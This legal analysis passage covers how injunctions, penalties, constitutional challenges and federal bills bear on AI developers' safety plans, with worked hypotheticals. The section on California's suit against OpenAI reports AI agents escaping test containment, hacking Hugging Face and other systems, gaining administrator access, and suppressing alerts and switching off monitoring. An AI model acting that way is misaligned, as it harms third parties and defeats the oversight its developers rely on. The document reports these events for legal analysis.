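Unlike a civil penalty, an injunction can stop a release before anyone is hurt. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer with the careful plan, is about to publish a model's weights without the outside check it promised. A court order issued the day before would keep the weights private, whereas a penalty the next year would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

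A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. In California the fines are small, at most $1,000 for each act of contempt. A judge can also jail the people responsible for up to five days, or jail someone who refuses to carry out an order until they comply. Executives fear contempt mainly because it can reach them personally. In a contempt case, the attorney general also no longer has to argue about what the plan meant and only has to prove that the company knew of the order and broke it.

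An injunction must be clear enough for the company to know what it forbids. A judge could not usefully order a developer to "follow its plan" if the plan promises only "proportionate safeguards". The judge would have to add precise terms that the plan left out, such as a named test and a deadline.

### From emergency order to final judgment

A case for an injunction can pass through three stages. In California they work roughly like this:

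| Stage | When | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Within days, sometimes hours | Great or irreparable harm would occur before a full hearing |
| Preliminary injunction | Weeks or months into the case; lasts until judgment | It is likely to win, and waiting would do more harm than the order |
| Permanent injunction | After trial, often years later | The company broke the law and is likely to do so again |

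Suppose a safety engineer tells the attorney general on Monday that Birch will publish the weights on Friday. The state could ask for a temporary restraining order on Tuesday, using the plan, the engineer's sworn statement and the test log. If the judge granted it, the court would have to hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if there was a good reason for delay. The evidence at that hearing would be mostly written.

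The second stage usually matters most, because a model held back two years for a trial would be obsolete. A government has an advantage at this stage. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that if a public body sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the possible harm to the public outweighs the possible harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the actual harms on each side. A developer could point to lost sales that it would never recover from the state.

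California has used this procedure against large technology companies before. In May 2020 the attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, and an appeals court upheld it in October. But the drivers' status never changed, because the courts had suspended the order during the appeal and voters approved a measure in November that exempted the companies.

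In California, an appeal automatically suspends a *mandatory* injunction, which requires the defendant to act and so changes the existing situation, but not a *prohibitory* one, which only forbids an action. An order not to publish a model's weights would therefore take effect at once. An order to withdraw a model that customers already use, or to build a new monitoring system, might have no effect until the appeal ended, unless a court decided otherwise. Judges look at an order's effect as well as its wording, so the state could not avoid the suspension just by phrasing every demand as a ban. The state therefore has good reason to act before a model is released.

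### Which laws provide for an injunction

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation, while most penalties would have applied only to violations that had caused harm or imminently threatened it. An earlier draft would also have let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", a line the California Assembly quoted in its analysis of the next bill.

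The California Legislature reversed that arrangement in its next bill, SB 53. The state can now seek a penalty when a developer breaks its plan, even if nobody was hurt, but the enforcement section provides no other remedy. The omission of injunctions looks deliberate, because the same act has detailed rules on them for whistleblowers. An employee who sues over retaliation can ask for a temporary order, which the court must grant in an appropriate form if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the whistleblower protections. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing.

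New York followed the same course. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed injunctions as well as penalties for breaches of a developer's main duties, but the amended act of March 2026 provides only for penalties in its section on violations. New York's attorney general still has an older power to seek orders against businesses that commit "repeated" illegal acts. That includes conduct affecting more than one person, so a single release used by thousands might qualify. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek an injunction under the state's consumer fraud law if a developer deceived people about its plan, whatever remedies the safety act itself allows.

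### The unfair competition law

California has a similar older law, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. SB 53 appears to leave it available, because the act's duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Unfair Competition Law provides the most useful of these existing remedies.

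Because unfair competition includes any "unlawful" business practice, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other statute. A company that breaks a labour or pollution law in the course of business also commits unfair competition, and a court can order it to stop. Failing to follow a published safety plan violates SB 53, so it should count as an unlawful practice too. A court can also enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, which would include Birch in the week before its release. Because the unfair competition law expressly provides for injunctions, the presumption from *IT Corp.* should apply, though it might not in a suit under SB 53 alone.

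A developer could argue that the legislature created a new duty together with a specific remedy, the penalty, and that courts often treat such a remedy as the only one. It could also argue that the clause on "existing law" preserves remedies for breaches of other statutes but does not extend them to breaches of SB 53. Neither argument seems strong enough. The Unfair Competition Law provides that its remedies add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly says otherwise, and SB 53 does not. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let bank customers sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal disclosure law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the federal law itself.

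This route also lets more plaintiffs sue. SB 53 allows only the attorney general to seek "a civil penalty described in this section," but it does not reserve other remedies. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue for unfair competition. So can a private person or group that lost money or property because of the practice, though only for an injunction or the return of money. An unfair competition suit can be filed within four years, whereas a suit for SB 53's own penalty probably has to be filed within one.

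No court appears to have ruled on whether a broken safety plan can support an injunction in this way.

### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the two entities that make up OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case arises from the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July. Bonta brought claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for *public nuisance*, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

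In the complaint's first claim, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. He also alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from those models, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and carried on despite evidence that its security could not contain them. If a judge agrees that the assurances were likely to mislead people, the practice was "fraudulent" even without proof that anyone relied on them.

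The second claim concerns danger rather than deception. Bonta argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. The complaint describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases of health information. In one case, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

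A public nuisance claim can lead to an expensive court order. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made paint companies pay for removing lead paint from older homes, decades after they had promoted it. The state had to prove that the companies knew of the hazard when they advertised the paint for use indoors. That may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and that it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

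OpenAI's best legal answer is probably that the July attack is over. Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, and may refuse one if the defendant has stopped in good faith and is unlikely to start again. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said in an August report that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own early-October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If that is right, the measures described in August had not solved the problem.

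### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but he alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he said the company instead handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

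OpenAI disputes this general account and told the BBC that it had been transparent and responsive to the attorney general's office, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can answer every letter promptly and still withhold the internal logs.

The dispute matters for safety plans too. If a developer can satisfy a subpoena by handing over blog posts, the attorney general may never learn whether it ran a promised test. The state gets stronger tools if it sues, because it can then question engineers under oath and ask the judge to penalise the company for withholding documents. But it has to file the lawsuit based on what it already knows.

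### What the state wants and what OpenAI answers

According to Xinhua, Bonta seeks orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. He also seeks the return of improperly obtained money or property, the surrender of profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The orders probably matter more than the penalties, even if the penalties are large. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, but could be far higher if it counted each misleading message to a customer, as California courts have done in other cases.

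An effective order would have to be specific. A judge might forbid OpenAI from testing hacking agents on any machine with a route to the internet, require staff to watch each such test, and make the company report every escape to the attorney general within a few days. OpenAI has voluntarily promised some of these measures, and an injunction would stop it from quietly dropping them. Many such cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an injunction without admitting that it broke the law, so OpenAI could become bound by testing rules that no legislature has passed.

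OpenAI said the lawsuit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the big AI laboratories have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases the company had found were low-severity, with little or no effect, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since July. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed similar attacks by their models.

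That complaint of unfairness is a weak legal defence, just as a driver cannot escape a speeding fine by pointing to other speeding cars. It could matter to the nuisance claim, where a judge must decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable and may ask what careful companies do. It helps less against the deception claim, because if every laboratory had the same trouble containing its agents, OpenAI had less reason to assure people that its own containment was secure.

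By mid-November OpenAI had not filed a response in court, and no judge had ruled on the allegations.

### Why SB 53 is missing from the front of the case

The complaint's caption and introduction don't mention SB 53, although Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI in the introduction of breaking its own policies. He could still rely on the act as one of the statutes that made OpenAI's conduct "unlawful", and he could add it later. The time limit for seeking penalties under SB 53 is probably one year, so for conduct in July 2026 he would have until July 2027.

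Bonta's choice to lead with older laws suggests three limits on SB 53. The act does not provide for an injunction, which is what he mainly wants. The state would also have to meet the act's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which does not apply to public nuisance. The act's adherence duty covers only OpenAI's published plan, and OpenAI had worded much of that plan so loosely that a breach would be hard to prove. The deception claim, by contrast, can use any misleading assurance to customers, including those in blog posts.

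But prosecutors often prefer a law that courts have interpreted for decades to one that no court has applied, so the complaint should not be read as an admission that SB 53 does not cover the tests. Keeping SB 53 in the background also lets Bonta avoid an argument with another state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, because one of its officials testified in August that the attack fell below the act's threshold for a reportable incident.

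### Requests to halt development

Other plaintiffs have asked for much broader orders. Florida has no safety-plan law, but in June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT. Three months later he asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep children off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

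The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The filing may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also facing investigations and the aftermath of the July attack. If it did, the request for an injunction alone had an effect that few penalties could match.

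Four nonprofits went further on 12 November and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Much of their evidence is warnings from the companies' own executives, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

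The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens an organisation's mission can count as such a loss, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. The size of the request is a larger difficulty, because a judge weighing the harms would have to compare the losses of five companies and everyone who uses their products with a danger that experts still argue about. A judge could much more easily order one company to run one test it had promised.

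### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Anthropic circulated a proposal in Congress that would let the federal government seek such orders itself. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge in Washington, DC, to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge could block it only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

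The evidence would come largely from independent evaluators registered with the department, who would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, so one who found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment would apparently have no duty to report it until the end.

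The draft goes beyond SB 53 by letting a court block a dangerous model whether or not the developer had followed its plan. But the government would have to prove that the risk is imminent as well as "foreseeable and material," the wording in SB 53.

Most cases could depend on the meaning of "imminent". Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 10,000 people within two years. The expected number of deaths is 100, twice the figure in the draft. The Commerce Department could argue that the risk is imminent because it exists from the day of release. The developer would reply that no disaster is imminent, because one will probably never happen. If the judge agreed with the developer, the department could block a model only when a disaster was close, and by then the model's weights might already be public.

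Safety advocates complained angrily that Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They objected partly because the draft would displace some state AI laws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* concludes that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. Any state attorney general can now at least ask a judge for an order, without having to show that 51 lives are at stake. The Commerce Department might also choose not to ask for an order if it wanted American companies to stay ahead of China.

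Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the company some credit because a test that a court can enforce is more useful than voluntary principles. But he warns that a regulated company tends to propose a standard it can meet, and he expects the main dispute to be over the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since June. The company's self-interest is a fair reason for suspicion, but the same criticism applies equally to the state laws, under which every developer sets its own thresholds.

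### The European Commission's power over models

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may, without first going to court, ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for such a request. The Commission must consider the measure "necessary and appropriate", and European law also requires the measure to be proportionate to the problem.

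The EU AI Act calls the measure a "request", but a provider that ignores one faces the same turnover-based fine as for other breaches, which is much heavier than a California contempt fine. There is no jail penalty, so a company that thought the model was worth more than the fine could in principle refuse. The provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but it normally has to comply while the case is pending.

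Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may start a *structured dialogue* with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This resembles a settlement with an agreed injunction, and may be the more common outcome because both sides avoid a public dispute over a recall.

The Commission's power to order a model off the market works best on released models that the provider still controls. A provider can switch off access through its website, but no regulator can recall weights that people have copied. Withdrawal also makes little difference to a model that was never on the market, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the July attack. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market yet.

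### A safe model and a dangerous one

The remedies differ most when a developer's compliance with its plan doesn't match the actual safety of its model. In the first case, Birch skips the outside confirmation that its plan requires and releases a model that took control of five simulated networks, but the safeguards work perfectly. In the second, Alder fully follows its weak plan and releases a model that could disable hospital networks on its own.

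| Legal basis | Birch: safe model, broken plan | Alder: dangerous model, plan followed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | Penalty | Nothing |
| Unfair competition law | Injunction possible | Injunction only if the release was unfair or Alder misled people |
| Public nuisance | Nothing | Injunction if the state proves the danger |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Penalty and injunction | Penalty and injunction if the risk was unreasonable |
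| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing | Court order if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| EU AI Act | Request to comply, if Birch also broke the Act | Request to reduce the risk, restrict or withdraw |

Birch skipped the check that would have shown its model was safe, so at first nobody knows that it is. If the attorney general went to court the week after the release, the sensible order would require Birch to complete the check within, say, 14 days and switch off the model's autonomous features until then. Withdrawing the whole model would hurt customers when a narrower order could reduce the risk. If the outside firm then confirmed that the safeguards blocked 99.8 percent of attempts, the order would no longer be needed. Birch would still owe a penalty, probably a small one. If it had skipped the check more than once, a judge might also require it to file the firm's confirmation before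 future releases.

This is worth the state's time even though nobody was in danger, because Birch didn't know that when it released the model. A developer that keeps skipping checks risks other people's lives, even if most of those checks would have found nothing.

Alder's case is harder for the state. Alder did not breach SB 53, so the state cannot base an unfair competition suit on a violation of that act. The attorney general could still argue that the release was "unfair" or a public nuisance. Alder would reply that the legislature considered a duty of care for AI developers in SB 1047 and then adopted a law without one. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that a business has a defence when a statute clearly permits its conduct, but not merely because no statute prohibits it. SB 53 doesn't declare any release lawful, and it leaves duties under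 other laws in place, so Alder's defence should fail.

The state would then have to prove through expert testimony that the model is dangerous, against a company that knows the model far better. Courts are reluctant to stop a nuisance that has not yet occurred, and usually require proof that harm is probable. A small chance of an enormous disaster is unlikely to meet that test. Until the model has hurt someone, the attorney general may find it easier to get an order against Birch than against Alder.

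## Constitutional and federal challenges to the state laws

When a state sues a developer for breaking its safety plan, the developer can argue that the law requiring the plan is invalid. Critics say the state laws force companies to speak and burden trade between states, and that federal policy overrides them. No company or government appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois SB 315 so far, so the best evidence of how courts would rule comes from lawsuits over similar laws.

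### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Applied to safety plans, the argument is:

1. A safety plan sets out a company's opinions about which dangers are serious and how much risk is acceptable.
2. A law that makes a company publish its opinions on a disputed public question must pass *strict scrutiny*, the hardest constitutional test.
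3. The plan requirement would fail that test, because California could reduce the risk without making anyone publish an opinion.
4. The requirement is therefore unconstitutional.

The first premise is the most doubtful, because plans also contain many facts, and courts apply less strict tests to laws that make a business disclose facts about what it sells.

| What the company must publish | What the state must show | Example |
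|---|---|---|
| Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome | A warning on a retail product |
| Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than it needs to be (*intermediate scrutiny*) | Greenhouse gases from the company's own operations |
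| Speech that is not commercial | The rule serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive rule would do (*strict scrutiny*) | The company's definition of hate speech |

Commercial speech usually means an offer to sell something. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also counts some statements about the terms of a sale.

The hate speech example comes from *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about social media. Judge Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, held that California probably could not make large platforms report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. California argued that the law required no company to have such definitions, only to report any it had. Smith thought this made little difference, because the reports would still reveal a company's views on intensely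 debated subjects. He also warned that if every required report about a business counted as commercial speech, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations.

Like the social media law, SB 53 has the awkward feature of making companies describe their policies under headings the state chose. But a safety plan covers the hazards of the company's own product, while the social media reports covered what other people are allowed to say. Smith also left open whether California could require platforms to publish their rules and describe in general how they enforce them, which is closer to what SB 53 requires.

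xAI has brought the first major test of these rules for AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a model. xAI asked a federal court to stop the attorney general from enforcing it, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused. In a July brief supporting California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summary to an ingredient label. In the part of the brief on whether disclosure is too burdensome, they cite documents that developers have already published, including xAI's own safety plan.

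xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A list of data sources is more plainly factual than a safety plan. If xAI wins, SB 53 will be in serious trouble, but if it loses, California will still have to defend the parts of a plan that contain opinions.

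### The climate ruling

The Ninth Circuit's latest decision on required disclosures, issued on 9 November 2026, is more worrying for California. In that case, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had asked for two state climate laws to be suspended. One of the laws came from Scott Wiener, the senator who later wrote SB 53, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

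A divided Ninth Circuit panel let California keep requiring large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company that matter to investors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

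The panel found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One would have made companies report emissions from sources they do not control, such as their suppliers, and the other would have made them publish the financial risks they face from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain events and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

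A summary of catastrophic risk is also a prediction about uncertain events, and often about what strangers such as terrorists will do with a model. The court's emphasis on investors is another difficulty for California, because safety plans mainly protect people who have no dealings with the developer and so are less closely tied to a sale or an investment than emissions figures are. California could answer that a bank or hospital choosing a model needs to know whether the model's agents might escape and attack the bank's or hospital's network.

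The state would also need evidence for the benefits it claims. In the climate case, it argued that the laws would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court rejected this because the record did not support it. California has no study showing that published safety plans make AI catastrophes less likely, and it could hardly have one within a year of the law taking effect. It would have to rely on other benefits, such as letting customers compare developers and helping legislators understand the technology.

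The climate ruling is preliminary and decides only whether California can enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues. The losing side may ask a larger panel of the court's judges to rehear the appeal. The ruling also does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in different circuits.

### Which parts of a plan are fact

A court would probably examine the required disclosures separately, since some are much more factual than others. Birch, the imaginary developer that tests its models on 40 simulated networks, might have to publish or report all of these:

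| Disclosure | Fact or judgement | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model took control of five networks | Fact about the product | Weak |
| An agent escaped on 3 March and injured someone | Fact, reported only to the state | Weak |
| Birch adds safeguards if a model takes control of four networks | Fact about the company's policy, based on a judgement | Moderate |
| The model's remaining catastrophic risk is low | Judgement and prediction | Strong |
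| Birch raised its threshold because four was too cautious | The company's reasons | Strong |

The threshold is the hardest item. Whether Birch uses the number four is a fact that anyone with its records can check. But Birch chose that number by deciding how much danger to tolerate, and the court in *X Corp.* did not accept that a company's opinion becomes commercial speech just because it is written into a policy. The threshold is probably better understood as part of how Birch makes its product, like the cooking temperature in a meat processor's plan. Disclosing it does not require Birch to take a position on whether AI in general endangers humanity.

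SB 53's requirement to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge. A developer that sincerely believes the danger is science fiction must still write about it using the state's definition. California can reply that the law does not prescribe the answer, so the developer may report that it assessed the risk and found none. However, the state lost when it made a similar argument in defence of its social media law.

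A developer would struggle to get all of SB 53 struck down on this ground. Someone who challenges an entire law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. SB 53 covers test results, contact details and incident reports as well as opinions. It also has a severability clause, which normally leads California courts to keep the valid parts of a law.

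The duty to follow a plan is safer still, because it regulates what a company does rather than what it says. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, California could argue that developers must still write a plan and comply with it. But the attorney general would find it much harder to check whether they had.

Winning this argument could also hurt developers. In the climate case, the court noted that California could limit emissions directly, which would restrict speech less than compulsory reports. By the same reasoning, forbidding the release of a dangerous model would restrict speech less than making its developer write about the danger. Developers might therefore escape a light duty to publish but face something closer to SB 1047, although they could argue that publishing a model's weights is itself speech.

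The objection gives little protection to a company that voluntarily makes false claims. No law required OpenAI to give the assurances about its testing that California is now challenging in court, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading statements that a company makes to sell its products.

### Interstate commerce

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, which leads to the second objection:

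1. A state's rule on how a developer manages a model affects that model wherever people use it.
2. California is therefore regulating business in the other 49 states.
3. The Constitution leaves trade between the states to Congress.
4. California's rule is therefore invalid.

The first premise is largely true, but the third is overstated. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this some limits on state laws even where Congress has not acted. These limits, known as the *dormant Commerce Clause*, do not stop a state from passing a law that affects business elsewhere.

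The current test comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so farmers there had to change their barns or give up the California market. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid if it has large practical effects outside the state.

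After *Ross*, a challenger can win mainly by showing that the law discriminates against businesses from other states, which usually makes the law invalid. It can also win by showing that the burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The justices disagreed about how to apply the *Pike* test to the pork law, and some doubted that judges can weigh a company's costs against a moral or health benefit. But six of the nine were willing to keep some form of the test.

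SB 53 does not discriminate against out-of-state developers, because it applies the same computing and revenue thresholds to every developer. Several of the companies it covers have their headquarters in California, so the law is unlikely to have been meant to protect local firms from outside competition.

The burden also looks modest. If plans, reports and audits cost a developer $5 million a year across all three states, that would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and almost nothing for the largest. The rules differ but do not conflict. A developer can write one plan detailed enough for New York, report incidents within New York's 72 hours, and satisfy California as well. The benefit to weigh against this burden is protection from a large cyberattack or epidemic, whose victims would include Californians. A developer would argue that this benefit is speculative, but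 judges rarely strike down a safety law because the disaster it addresses has not happened yet.

A better version of the argument would challenge how the law applies in a particular case. The court in *Ross* left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 does not expressly require a connection to the state. If a Texas company trained a model in Texas and sold it only to Texans, California would find it very hard to enforce the law against that company. No large developer operates this way, and a court could read the act as not applying to one that did.

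Companies have not relied much on the Commerce Clause in similar cases. X Corp. included a Commerce Clause claim in its lawsuit but left it out of its request for a preliminary injunction. Business groups also raised one against the climate laws, but they won in November on free speech grounds.

### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It declares a policy of keeping the national rules on AI as light as possible and criticises a patchwork of state laws. The third objection is that the state safety laws conflict with this policy:

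1. Federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it.
2. The president has set a federal policy of minimal regulation of AI.
3. State safety-plan laws conflict with that policy.
4. They therefore no longer apply.

Federal policy, unlike federal law, is not supreme over state law. The Constitution gives that status to three things: the Constitution itself, treaties, and laws made under the Constitution, which means acts of Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can tell them to bring a lawsuit or write a rule, but it cannot repeal a California law or an act of Congress.

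A federal agency's rule can override state law only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The order asks the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Any such rule would probably lead to a lawsuit over whether Congress gave the commission authority over AI developers.

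The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous, including laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It directs the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Justice Department set up that task force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. That argument would not help against a safety-plan law, which does not require anyone to consider race or sex. The department would have to use the free-speech or commerce arguments instead, and the president's order does not legally strengthen either one. The department does not appear to have sued over any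 of the three safety-plan laws.

The order may have had more influence outside the courts. New York's legislature weakened the RAISE Act in the months after Trump signed the order, although Governor Hochul had objected to parts of the bill for her own reasons. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage other states from passing similar laws, even if the federal government would probably lose.

### The bills in Congress

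Congress could displace the state laws simply by passing a statute that says so. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting any federal safety duty in their place. The Senate removed that proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The main drafts of 2026 offer something in exchange:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | What it would put in their place |
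|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcement | No federal safety duty |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" | A duty on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Displaces some state AI laws | Court orders against imminent catastrophic risks |

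Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would replace at least part of what the states require, but a duty to disclose precautions is weaker than a duty to follow them. It would preserve the main feature of SB 53 only if it also allowed penalties for developers that break their own plans. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

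The phrase "targeting the development of AI models" would also cause disputes. A plan for managing risk during training clearly concerns development, but California could argue that the report a developer publishes when it releases a model concerns the model's sale, and that whistleblower protections are employment law. General laws such as California's Unfair Competition Law do not target AI at all, so the attorney general could probably still sue developers for misleading the public, but could no longer claim that breaking a safety plan is unlawful in itself.

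If Congress passed the three-year ban in early 2027, Illinois could not enforce its plan and audit duties, which start in January 2028, until early 2030. New York's law would have been in force for only a few weeks when the ban began. Developers could go the full three years without an outside audit unless the federal law required one.

The Senate draft would replace the safety plans required by state laws with much stronger federal powers. Like SB 1047's, the duty of care that Stan describes could make a developer liable even if it had followed its plan. Some safety advocates might accept that trade, but they would depend on federal officials to act, as they would under Anthropic's draft.

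Another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

### When California defers to federal rules

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as California's and must aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to the state. A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell the office, and it violates SB 53 if it then fails to meet that standard.

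This lets California's attorney general enforce a federal guidance document that might carry no penalty of its own. It also spares developers from reporting the same incident twice. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, so the federal government could not weaken the reporting duty by relaxing its standard.

The provision covers only incident reports. A developer must still publish its safety plan and transparency reports, and follow the plan. If Congress required federal safety plans without displacing state law, developers would have to comply with both sets of rules.

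## Whether the plans constrain developers

A safety plan *constrains* a developer if the legal duty to write and follow it makes the developer accept a burden it would otherwise have avoided, such as a delayed release, lost sales, or the staff time and computing power that a test uses. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer with the careful plan, has promised that an outside firm will check its safeguards. The law constrains Birch if its managers want to skip the check to meet a launch date and give in only because a lawyer tells them that skipping it would be illegal, but not if Birch values the check and would have paid for it anyway.

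An outsider sees only that a developer promised a check and completed it, whether or not the developer would have done the check without the plan. A perfect record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the plan constrains the developer.

A law can also constrain a developer by holding it to a promise it made willingly. Birch may be glad to promise the check in January, when no rival is close, but regret the promise in June, when one is. The law would still require Birch to do the check.

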